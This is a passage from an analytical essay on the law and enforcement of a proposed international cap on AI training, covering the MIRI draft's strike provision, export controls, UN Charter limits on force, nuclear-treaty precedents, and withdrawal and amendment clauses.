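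If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can go to the Executive Council. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", the draft's term for measures that include sabotage and military strikes. But the United States and China each have a veto on the Council, even when accused, so it could punish other countries, such as Brazil, but not the two most able to build superintelligence.

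Scher and colleagues took much of this procedure from the CWC, whose governing bodies can suspend a party's rights, recommend collective measures and take the most serious cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. They suggest that their proposed Council's recommendations could also go to the UN.

Syria's case shows the limits of referring violations to the Security Council. Syria joined the CWC in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus, and the Council warned that it would impose measures if Syria did not comply. In 2016 international investigators found that Syrian forces had used chlorine as a weapon. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. Syrian forces used sarin again that April, and in November Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. The CWC's parties suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. A referral from an AI agreement would achieve little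 against a country that a permanent member wanted to protect.

### Refusing to sell

Denying equipment is the main peaceful way to restrain outsiders. In 1974 India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The next year seven exporting countries began meeting in London. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, including China and Russia. The members agree on lists of nuclear equipment and on conditions for selling it. They also tell each other when they refuse a sale of dual-use goods, so that the buyer can't simply go to another member. These guidelines are political commitments, and each government issues its own licences.

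The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, covers conventional weapons and dual-use technology, including some chips and chipmaking equipment. A member may approve a sale that another has refused, and need only report it afterwards.

Both groups decide by consensus. This has badly hampered Wassenaar since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, because Russia is one of its 42 members and can block new controls. The United States and several allies have since adopted matching controls outside Wassenaar, including some in 2024 on quantum computers and chipmaking tools. China has never been a member.

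Export controls have also failed to stop some transfers. In the 1980s Iraq bought equipment for its secret nuclear programme from German and other Western companies, partly because the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list did not yet cover dual-use machine tools. The factory that supplied the Khan network was in Malaysia, which was outside the group. China joined in 2004 and afterwards supplied Pakistan with two more reactors, arguing that an older deal covered them.

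Smugglers also brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, according to an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Even the lowest figure is about 13 times the 780 H100s that could complete a forbidden training run in a month.

The MIRI draft would turn the exporters' voluntary restraint into a duty. MIRI expects this to weaken outsiders gradually, as their existing chips wear out or become obsolete. It also wants researchers who do forbidden work to risk arrest even if they move to a non-party. A party can make such work a crime for its citizens wherever they do it, but its police could not lawfully arrest them in a non-party's territory.

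North Korea and Iran are mixed evidence at best that the world can deal with states that pursue forbidden technology, though MIRI cites both as good examples. Sanctions impoverished North Korea, but it still built dozens of warheads, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored the sanctions. Sabotage delayed Iran's programme but did not end it.

### What Article XII allows

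Article XII of the draft covers cases where milder measures have failed or would take too long. It applies to parties and non-parties alike, and works as follows:

1. A party has credible evidence that someone is working toward superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to start.
2. Unless time is short, it first tries other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.
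3. It may then take "necessary and proportionate" action, which can mean cyber sabotage, seizing chips or bombing AI hardware.
4. It publishes a statement that names the targets and explains when it will stop.
5. It stops once the threat has gone.
6. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

No one has to approve a strike beforehand, so the United States could bomb a suspicious building in Kazakhstan without China's agreement, even though it would need that agreement to send a challenge inspection there. If the United States or China carried out a strike, it could also veto any criticism in the later review.

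The draft forbids using such action as a pretext for annexation, regime change or seizing resources. It protects civilians less than the laws of war do, because parties must limit harm only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", while the laws of war forbid an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive. Those laws also allow attacks only on objects that make an effective contribution to military action, which a drug company's data centre may not. The trigger for action also has a drafting flaw, because a non-party can't violate an agreement it never accepted.

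### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state's territory or political independence. The ban is also customary law, as a paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes, so it protects every state. The Charter has two exceptions: the Security Council may authorise force under Article 42, and states may defend themselves or an ally under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". Article XII relies on Article 51 and adds that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" because superintelligence could arrive quickly.

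Lawyers disagree about how early a state may act in self-defence. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer cited by Middle East Eye, distinguishes three positions. The strictest requires a state to wait until an attack has occurred. The middle one also allows it to act against an imminent attack. The broadest, which most international lawyers consider untenable, allows it to act against a threat that could appear in the future.

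The middle position goes back to 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. In the correspondence that followed, the United States argued that self-defence required a need so pressing that it left "no choice of means". Some lawyers now ask whether a state has reached its last feasible opportunity to stop an attack, instead of how soon the attack will come. According to an article on Völkerrechtsblog, a German international-law blog, this test requires that the enemy has irrevocably committed itself to attack and that no later or peaceful chance to stop it remains.

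Superintelligence doesn't fit any of these positions well. The drafters mainly fear that a developer will lose control of its AI, and a developer that intends no harm has not committed itself to an attack. The harm could be far worse than a war, but Article 51 requires an armed attack, however great the harm. The self-defence argument would be stronger against a government that planned to use superintelligence to conquer others.

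International law also lets a state plead necessity when breaking a rule was its only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. In 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. No government protested. This case is closer to what the drafters have in mind, since nobody had attacked Britain. But a wreck at sea is very different from a building in another country, and necessity can't excuse breaching a rule as basic as the ban on aggression.

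Cyber sabotage would be easier to justify legally. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, on sabotaging a rival's AI, concludes that most cyber operations probably fall short of a use of force. Many lawyers consider Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, a use of force, but no government has taken that position. Burning out a rival's chips might also count as one, while corrupting a training run might not. Operations that fall short of a use of force must still respect other rules, such as the one against coercive interference in another state's affairs.

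### Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started. Israel said it had acted in self-defence against a future Iraqi bomb. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)* condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter and a serious threat to the whole IAEA safeguards system, because Iraq had accepted inspections and the Agency had found nothing wrong. The resolution also declared Iraq entitled to redress. All fifteen Council members, including the United States, voted for it.

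The Council imposed no sanctions, and Israel paid no compensation. Iraq began running its nuclear program in secret, and some historians think the attack made Saddam Hussein more determined to build a bomb.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards duties, and Israel attacked the next day. On 22 June American bombers and submarines hit three Iranian nuclear sites. *United States Bombs Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Galbraith 2025) sets out both countries' legal claims. Israel told the UN Security Council that an Iranian attack was imminent and that this was the "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. It also argued that it was already in an armed conflict with Iran, since the two had exchanged strikes in 2024. The United States said it was defending Israel, so its case depended on Israel's.

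At an emergency meeting of the Council, China, Russia, Pakistan, Algeria, Iraq and Sierra Leone doubted or rejected the American case. Only Israel clearly supported it. Most legal commentary was also critical. Milanovic called the Israeli attack "almost certainly illegal". Some experts accepted the argument that a conflict already existed, but Galbraith notes that the time since Iran's last direct strikes and the scale of Israel's attack raise serious doubts about whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

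Terry Gill, a professor of military law, concludes in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that states have not acquired a separate right to use force against the spread of dangerous weapons. The muted reaction to Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor did not create one, because silence does not establish a legal right. Gill also notes that negotiations with Iran were still under way when the bombing started.

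Unlike in 1981, the Council condemned nobody in 2025, and the United States could have vetoed any attempt to do so. Governments were no more critical when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) calls the attack a manifest violation of the Charter, but reports that Canada and Australia supported the United States in acting to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Britain, France and Germany said only that they had not taken part.

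The law therefore seems not to have changed, but the political consequences of breaking it have become less severe, at least for a superpower. Gill thinks states may tolerate unlawful force if a negotiated settlement is practically impossible and the attacker does no more than the emergency requires, as they arguably tolerated the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962. Under those conditions, states might tolerate a single strike on an empty data centre after talks had failed. The drafters of a treaty could reasonably hope for that tolerance, but they could not write a right to strike into the treaty.

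### A promise that outsiders can ignore

The parties to the MIRI draft would agree that strikes meeting its conditions are not aggression, and would promise not to retaliate. But a treaty can't take away a non-party's rights, so a non-party that was bombed could still call the strike aggression, defend itself and ask its allies for help. If Turkey stayed out and China bombed a Turkish data centre, the other NATO members would still have to assist Turkey under the North Atlantic Treaty, even if they had promised China not to retaliate.

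The clause might even make the whole agreement void. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, meaning a rule so fundamental that states cannot agree to set it aside. The International Commission of Jurists' *Iran/United States* (2025) describes the ban on force as such a norm, and most lawyers agree that at least the ban on aggression is one. Article 44 does not allow the rest of the treaty to stay in force without the conflicting clause. If Article XII conflicted with the ban when governments concluded the agreement, the FLOP limits and inspections would therefore be void too.

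A court would try hard to avoid voiding the treaty. Article XII refers to the Charter and requires necessity and proportionality, so judges could read it as permitting only force that is already lawful. The clause would then be harmless but would add no right to strike. No international court seems ever to have voided a treaty under Article 53. Still, the clause would give any government that wanted to escape the agreement a useful argument.

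Under Article 52, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening unlawful force, so a country that joined to avoid an airstrike could later deny that it was ever bound.

### Would states strike anyway?

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement might not need to mention force, since similar agreements often leave it implicit. They include it because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences in advance, and because a written rule can limit what governments would do anyway. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, likewise predicts that states will respond to a rival's bid for superintelligence with espionage, then covert sabotage and, in dire circumstances, wider hostilities. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that stabilising measures could turn the impulse to sabotage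 into a system of deterrence.

Others doubt that a treaty would need military enforcement. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) quotes a 2023 essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, urged governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". It replies that rational governments would have little reason to cheat if they understood the danger, and that fear of an arms race might be enough to enforce the treaty. That would hold only if every capable government shared this view of the danger, and Article XII is meant for any government that does not.

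Critics can also object that Article XII would provide a pretext, because each party would judge for itself whether its evidence was credible. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist, and judging a data centre's purpose from outside is harder than identifying a weapons stockpile. A state could be tempted to call a commercial rival's data centre a threat.

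Escalation is an even greater danger, because several of the countries best able to build large models have nuclear weapons. Barnett and Scher, two of the MIRI drafters, published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) six months before their treaty text. The report compares four possible futures, and rates the risk of war as high if AI is restrained through threats of sabotage and low under an internationally agreed halt. Article XII would bring some of the danger of the sabotage scenario into an agreed halt.

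Civilians could suffer even from an accurate strike. After attacks on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in 2026, some banks there reported outages, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026).

The threat of attack might also drive states away from an agreement. In September, members of Iran's parliament submitted a bill to leave the NPT, according to Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster. On 1 November, Iran's top security official suggested that the country could withdraw if hostilities resumed, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Iran hasn't left, and it had threatened to do so before the strikes. But under an AI agreement, a government would have to tell inspectors where its chips were, and other parties could use that information to choose what to bomb.

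The drafters are probably right that some states would use force whatever the treaty said. That justifies limiting force but not authorising it. A revised article could state that nothing in the agreement authorises force, and still require any party that used it to publish its reasons, spare civilians and stop when the threat ended. This version would deter somewhat less, since governments would be promising less, but it would remove most of the conflict with the UN Charter.

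### Versions that might be lawful

The Security Council could authorise a strike if it found a threat to the peace and judged that measures short of force would not be enough. In November 1990, it authorised states to use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. A panel advising UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan argued in 2004 that anyone with good evidence for preventive action should take it to the Council. Authorisation would also bind outsiders, but any permanent member could veto it, and the training run might finish before the Council reached a decision.

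Supporters of a cap might therefore want the Council to authorise force in advance, to be used only if inspectors reported a certain kind of violation. That could lead to a dispute like the one in 2003, when the United States and Britain claimed that Iraq's failure to disarm had revived the Council's 1990 authorisation of force, while France, Russia and many lawyers insisted that only the Council could decide that. To avoid this, a standing authorisation for AI would need an expiry date and a named body to confirm the violation. Permission to stop shipments would be easier to obtain. In 2016 the Council let states inspect ships off Libya that they suspected of carrying arms, and it could do the same for ships suspected of smuggling chips.

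Parties could instead consent in advance to action on their own territory, since force a government has validly accepted does not violate the ban on the use of force. The 2004 ship-boarding agreements that the United States made with Liberia and Panama work this way on a small scale. If an American crew suspects that a Liberian or Panamanian ship is carrying weapons of mass destruction, it may board if the flag state does not answer a request to board within two hours.

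Broader consent has a troubled history. A 1960 treaty let Britain, Greece and Turkey each act alone to protect the constitution of Cyprus. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974 after a coup backed by Greece's rulers, and Turkish troops are still there. The African Union's founding treaty lets it intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. In December 2015 the Union's security council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi, where it feared mass killing. Burundi's government said it would treat the troops as invaders, and the Union's leaders dropped the plan.

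It is unclear whether a government's earlier consent remains valid if it objects when soldiers are sent in, and the soldiers would face the same resistance either way. An AI agreement could partly avoid this problem by having parties accept chips that stop working unless inspectors renew a digital licence every few weeks. Inspectors could then shut down a violator's chips without entering the country, though engineers have yet to build locks that a determined government couldn't break. Non-parties would not have agreed to any of this, so the lawful options against them would still be persuasion, refusing to trade and going to the Security Council.

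## Changing, suspending and leaving the agreement

A training cap would have to last for years, through changes in the technology and in the governments that agreed to it. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a state can leave a treaty on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 does not allow a state to leave unless the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state that leaves on either of those grounds must give at least twelve months' notice.

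The UN has applied this presumption. In August 1997 North Korea announced that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The Secretary-General replied that the country could leave only if every other party agreed. North Korea stayed, and in 2000 it sent the covenant's monitoring committee another report.

If drafters left out an exit clause to make a cap permanent, a government that badly wanted to train a larger model would probably break the agreement instead of leaving it, and other governments would lose the warning that a notice period gives them. Many legislatures would also refuse to ratify a treaty without an exit clause.

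### Breach and changed circumstances

A party can stop performing a treaty if another party commits a material breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the injured side in a two-party treaty may suspend or end it. If there are more parties, the others can suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement. A single party may suspend its own duties if the breach specially affects that party or radically changes every party's position.

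A forbidden training run would probably meet that last test. If China trained a model far above the cap, the United States could suspend its own duties without waiting for Brazil to agree. It would normally have to give three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. Article 72 also forbids a state from doing anything during a suspension that would obstruct the treaty's resumption. An American training run in response might obstruct it, because nobody can reliably undo the creation of a model.

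Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a party to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. In 1997 the International Court of Justice refused to let Hungary use this rule to leave a 1977 treaty on building dams on the Danube. Hungary had cited the end of communism, the project's poor economics and new environmental knowledge.

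In a July 2026 study of how an AI agreement might end, Finke writes that a party would most likely invoke Article 62 if a non-party gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the parties have. That argument would be weak under the MIRI draft, because Article 62 covers only unforeseen changes. The drafters foresaw this danger and included detailed rules on non-parties to address it. A party that cited better algorithms would face the same objection.

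### The "extraordinary events" clause

Arms-control treaties usually include their own withdrawal clause. Since the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the standard clause has let a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The departing state judges this for itself, so the clause mainly requires it to give advance notice and, in most treaties, to explain its reasons.

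| Treaty | Exit clause | Notice | Must the state give reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Article IV | 3 months | No |
| NPT, 1968 | Article X | 3 months | Yes, to the parties and the Security Council |
| BWC, 1972 | Article XIII | 3 months | Yes, to the parties and the Security Council |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Article XV | 6 months | Yes, to the other party |
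| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Article XV | 6 months | Yes, to the other party |
| START, 1991 | Article XVII | 6 months | Yes, to the other parties |
| CWC, 1993 | Article XVI | 90 days | Yes, to the parties and the Security Council |
| New START, 2010 | Article XIV | 3 months | Yes, to the other party |
| Nuclear ban treaty, 2017 | Article 17 | 12 months | Yes |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | Article XV | 12 months | No |

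The nuclear ban treaty has an unusual rule that a state fighting a war when its twelve-month withdrawal notice ends stays bound until the war is over.

### North Korea's two exits

On 12 March 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. It objected to a joint American and South Korean military exercise and to the IAEA's demand to see two suspected waste sites. After talks with American diplomats in New York, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

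That deal broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. This argument was poor because the treaty has no procedure for pausing a notice, and a state that cancels one would have to start again. But the other parties never agreed on whether North Korea had left. At their meeting that spring, the chairman kept the country's nameplate himself so that they would not have to decide the question.

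The notice period was useful the first time North Korea announced its withdrawal, because it gave diplomats a deadline and led to an eight-year freeze on plutonium production. The second time, North Korea gave only one day's notice, and the Security Council imposed no sanctions until the country tested a bomb in 2006.

In 2009 the Council tried to discourage this kind of exit. Resolution 1887 affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving the NPT. It also encouraged nuclear exporters to reserve the right to take back what they had sold to a state that left its inspection agreement. AI chip suppliers could write the same condition into their contracts, although a country that had decided to leave might refuse to return the chips.

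### The missile treaties

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against each other's missiles, so that neither country could strike first and expect to survive the retaliation. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal, saying that the treaty kept the United States from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue" states. The United States began building missile-defence silos in Alaska within days of the treaty's end in June 2002.

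President Putin called the American withdrawal a mistake but had no legal means to stop it. Russia responded by abandoning START II, a treaty not yet in force that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. Three weeks earlier, the two presidents had signed a new treaty on warhead numbers, but it was far shorter than START and had no inspections of its own. In 2018 Putin presented several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to the withdrawal.

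Bush did not ask Congress to approve the exit. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued, and a court dismissed the case. Congress has since tried to limit this power for one treaty. In December 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without a two-thirds vote in the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could attach a similar rule to a training cap, though no court has yet tested the NATO law.

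The INF Treaty ended over an accusation of cheating. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing such a missile, and Russia later insisted that its range was under 500 kilometres. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so neither side could use them to settle the dispute. In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the treaty, citing a Russian breach, and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. The treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later, the American military tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

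President Trump also cited China as a reason to leave. It had never been a party, so it had been free to build hundreds of these missiles. A training cap could fail for the same two reasons: inspectors can't resolve a suspected violation, or a rival outside the agreement is growing. The second would be less likely if the cap included both the United States and China from the start.

### New START runs out

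New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. On 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, alleging American breaches and citing American support for Ukraine. The treaty had no suspension clause, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid. Russia said it would keep to the limits, but it stopped sharing data and refused inspections. The United States then withheld its own data.

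Russia's suspension of New START left a warhead limit that neither side could check properly. The State Department later reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit during parts of 2024, but it could not be sure. A similar suspension would do more harm to a cap on AI training, because a single hidden training run could produce the model that the cap is meant to prevent, while a few extra warheads hardly matter among 1,550.

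New START expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021. Mamrov (2026) recalls in *Гатилов*, on the Russian state news site Vesti, that Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. Washington preferred to work for a "better" agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

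Nothing comparable has replaced New START. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, with little agreement on what should follow. By July, according to Mamrov, Russia's ambassador in Geneva said the United States had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back on missiles and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons again. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

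On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the statement also gave no timetable, and that Putin said afterwards nobody would be forced to comply with it. It was a hopeful sign that Xi did not repeat China's usual position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

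The United States let a working limit lapse because it hoped for a better one, and ten months later it still has no replacement. Governments will probably be tempted to do the same whenever a training cap comes up for renewal, particularly if a new government thinks its country is ahead.

### Ending a cap because it has worked

Finke examined how eight arms-control and environmental regimes can end: START, the Washington Naval Treaty, the NPT, the nuclear ban treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the BWC, the Paris climate agreement and the ozone treaties. None has criteria for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit rules mainly concern states that want to leave before then.

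For most of these treaties the gap does no harm, because nobody expects weapons such as anthrax bombs to become safe. But many supporters of a training cap want to lift it once developers can control more powerful AI. Finke therefore rates seven possible conditions for raising the cap. In the table, "accuracy" means how well a condition tracks whether the danger has fallen, and "sovereignty" means how much freedom it leaves each state. "Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI.

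| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A set end date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A party's claim of extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
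| Leave the condition to a later decision | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Finke considers accuracy the most important of the four, which favours progress in preparedness. Such progress is also hard to define. The parties could appoint a council of experts to judge it, but a government might weigh unemployment or military risks differently and reject the council's verdict.

Technical tests can also mislead. In an example Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the private test would have relaxed the cap too early.

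The other conditions are easier to exploit. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause AI incidents on purpose. If lifting the cap required a joint project that included a particular country, that country could keep the cap in force by refusing to join. With a fixed end date, developers could spend the last year preparing for a very large training run.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, with the restrictions in force from the start. During those five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the restrictions. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and wider social harm. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

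The plan sensibly allows for how little anyone knows today, and a short term would make the cap easier to sign. Its weakness is that an extension needs fresh agreement, which a government that wanted the cap to end could refuse, as the United States in effect did with New START's limits. The parties could reverse the default, so that the cap continued unless a large majority that included both the United States and China voted to end it. Agreement on such a cap would be harder to reach, but the cap would be much less likely to lapse by accident.

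### Four months' notice

Finke would also let a party withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which a non-party obtains enough chips to match the leading countries and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, so a party that saw the work begin could leave in time to stay ahead. Four months is fairly short by past standards. In a study of 86 international agreements that Finke cites, only about 28 percent had shorter notice periods.

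The calculation changes if the departing state already has its chips. The next table uses the same assumptions as the earlier estimates for inspectors, with H100s running at half their 16-bit peak. The 10²⁶ FLOP column again only illustrates where danger might begin.

| H100s already installed | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 7.7 months |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days |
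| 1,000,000 | 34 minutes | 2.3 days |

A state with 100,000 H100s that obeyed the cap until its last day could use the notice period to prepare its code and data, then finish training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP less than five months after giving notice. If it broke the cap during the notice period, other governments would have about three weeks to react, or hours if a smaller run was enough. Four months' notice might be long enough for negotiations, as North Korea's first notice was, but it would not keep a departing state from starting to train almost at once.

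What happens to the chips therefore matters more than the notice period. Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, a departing state would have twelve months to send its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment out of the country, or disable them permanently under supervision. It would then have to build new data centres and find a supplier, while the remaining parties refused to sell to it. The drafters acknowledge they know of no other withdrawal clause that goes this far.

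A small country that left might comply, but the United States or China almost certainly would not, because it would be giving up very valuable hardware just when it had decided it needed it. The draft also requires the Executive Council to approve where the chips go. Both countries would still sit on the Council, so either could obstruct its own disarmament while departing.

The parties could improve the withdrawal clause by requiring a departing state to switch off its largest clusters within days of giving notice, which inspectors can easily confirm. They could also delay withdrawal until inspectors certify that the state has completed the remaining steps, much as the nuclear ban treaty binds a withdrawing state that is at war until the war ends. These rules would not restrain a determined great power, but if it refused to switch off its clusters, other governments would at least learn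 what it intended months earlier than they would from a training run.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger options. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters to shut the clusters down permanently, or keep important hardware in third countries that could confiscate it. Either option would severely penalize a country for leaving. It would also give a rival power over a large part of that country's economy during any unrelated crisis, and Russia's use of New START as leverage in the dispute over Ukraine suggests that fear of this would be reasonable.

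### Changing the number quickly

Parties will have less reason to leave if they can adjust the agreement. Under the default rules in Articles 39 and 40 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, every party may help negotiate an amendment, and the amendment binds only those that accept it. If most parties lowered the cap to 10²³ FLOP and France refused, France could keep training up to 10²⁴, and the other parties would owe France only what the original text required.

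Even a simplified procedure for changing a treaty can be slow. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its parties update the schedules of chemicals without a full amendment, yet the new entries for Novichok nerve agents took effect only in June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack. If training efficiency tripled each year, the computation needed for a given result would fall almost twelvefold in that time. The ozone treaty's adjustment procedure is quicker but still takes about a year.

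The MIRI draft has three speeds:

- **Emergency changes.** The head of the technical body can change the FLOP thresholds, the limit on unregistered hardware or the boundaries of forbidden research at once, if waiting would pose a security risk. After thirty days the change lapses unless the Executive Council approves it.
- **Technical changes.** The technical body can revise definitions and thresholds in the ordinary way, but either the United States or China can veto the revision.
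- **Amendments.** The Executive Council can rewrite the articles themselves for every party.

Thirty days is a sensible length for the emergency power because it is long enough to stop a suspicious run and examine the evidence, but too short for one official to remake the agreement. The drafters should add a rule against reissuing the same change as soon as it expires, and should give owners time to comply when the hardware limit falls. The original agreement would allow 120 days to register and move large clusters, but an emergency cut from 16 H100s to eight could put a small laboratory in breach immediately.

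The vetoes cause a different problem after the thirty days. Scher and colleagues want changes to require consensus so that nobody can easily weaken the limits under short-term pressure. But a fixed cap becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve, so a member that wanted looser limits would only have to block every reduction. To avoid this, the parties could agree at the start on a schedule for lowering the cap, like the one suggested for a Security Council resolution, and require consensus to pause it. They could also set a floor and require a new decision to go below it, which would limit the damage if efficiency improved more slowly than expected.

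Faster decisions also give member countries less say. A country that joined the MIRI agreement would consent once, in advance, to whatever the United States and China later decided, and could leave only by surrendering its large chip clusters. International law allows a state to accept such terms, but the French or Indian parliament might well refuse them.

The whaling treaty of 1946 better protects a member's right to refuse new rules. Members can change the hunting rules by a three-quarters vote, but any member that objects within 90 days is exempt. When they voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, Norway objected and later resumed its commercial hunt in 1993. Japan also objected, dropped its objection under American pressure, and left in 2019 to resume commercial whaling. A right to opt out would be just as damaging to a training cap, because the countries most likely to use it would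 be those with the most chips.

As a compromise, states could consent in advance to a range of changes. The treaty could allow the technical body to lower the cap by up to a factor of three a year, which would match the efficiency gains that Scher and colleagues assume, and require a vote of a broader council for larger cuts. It could also let a party that was outvoted on a larger cut leave on easier terms, keeping its chips under inspection instead of giving them up. Before signing, each government would know the most that others could impose on it.
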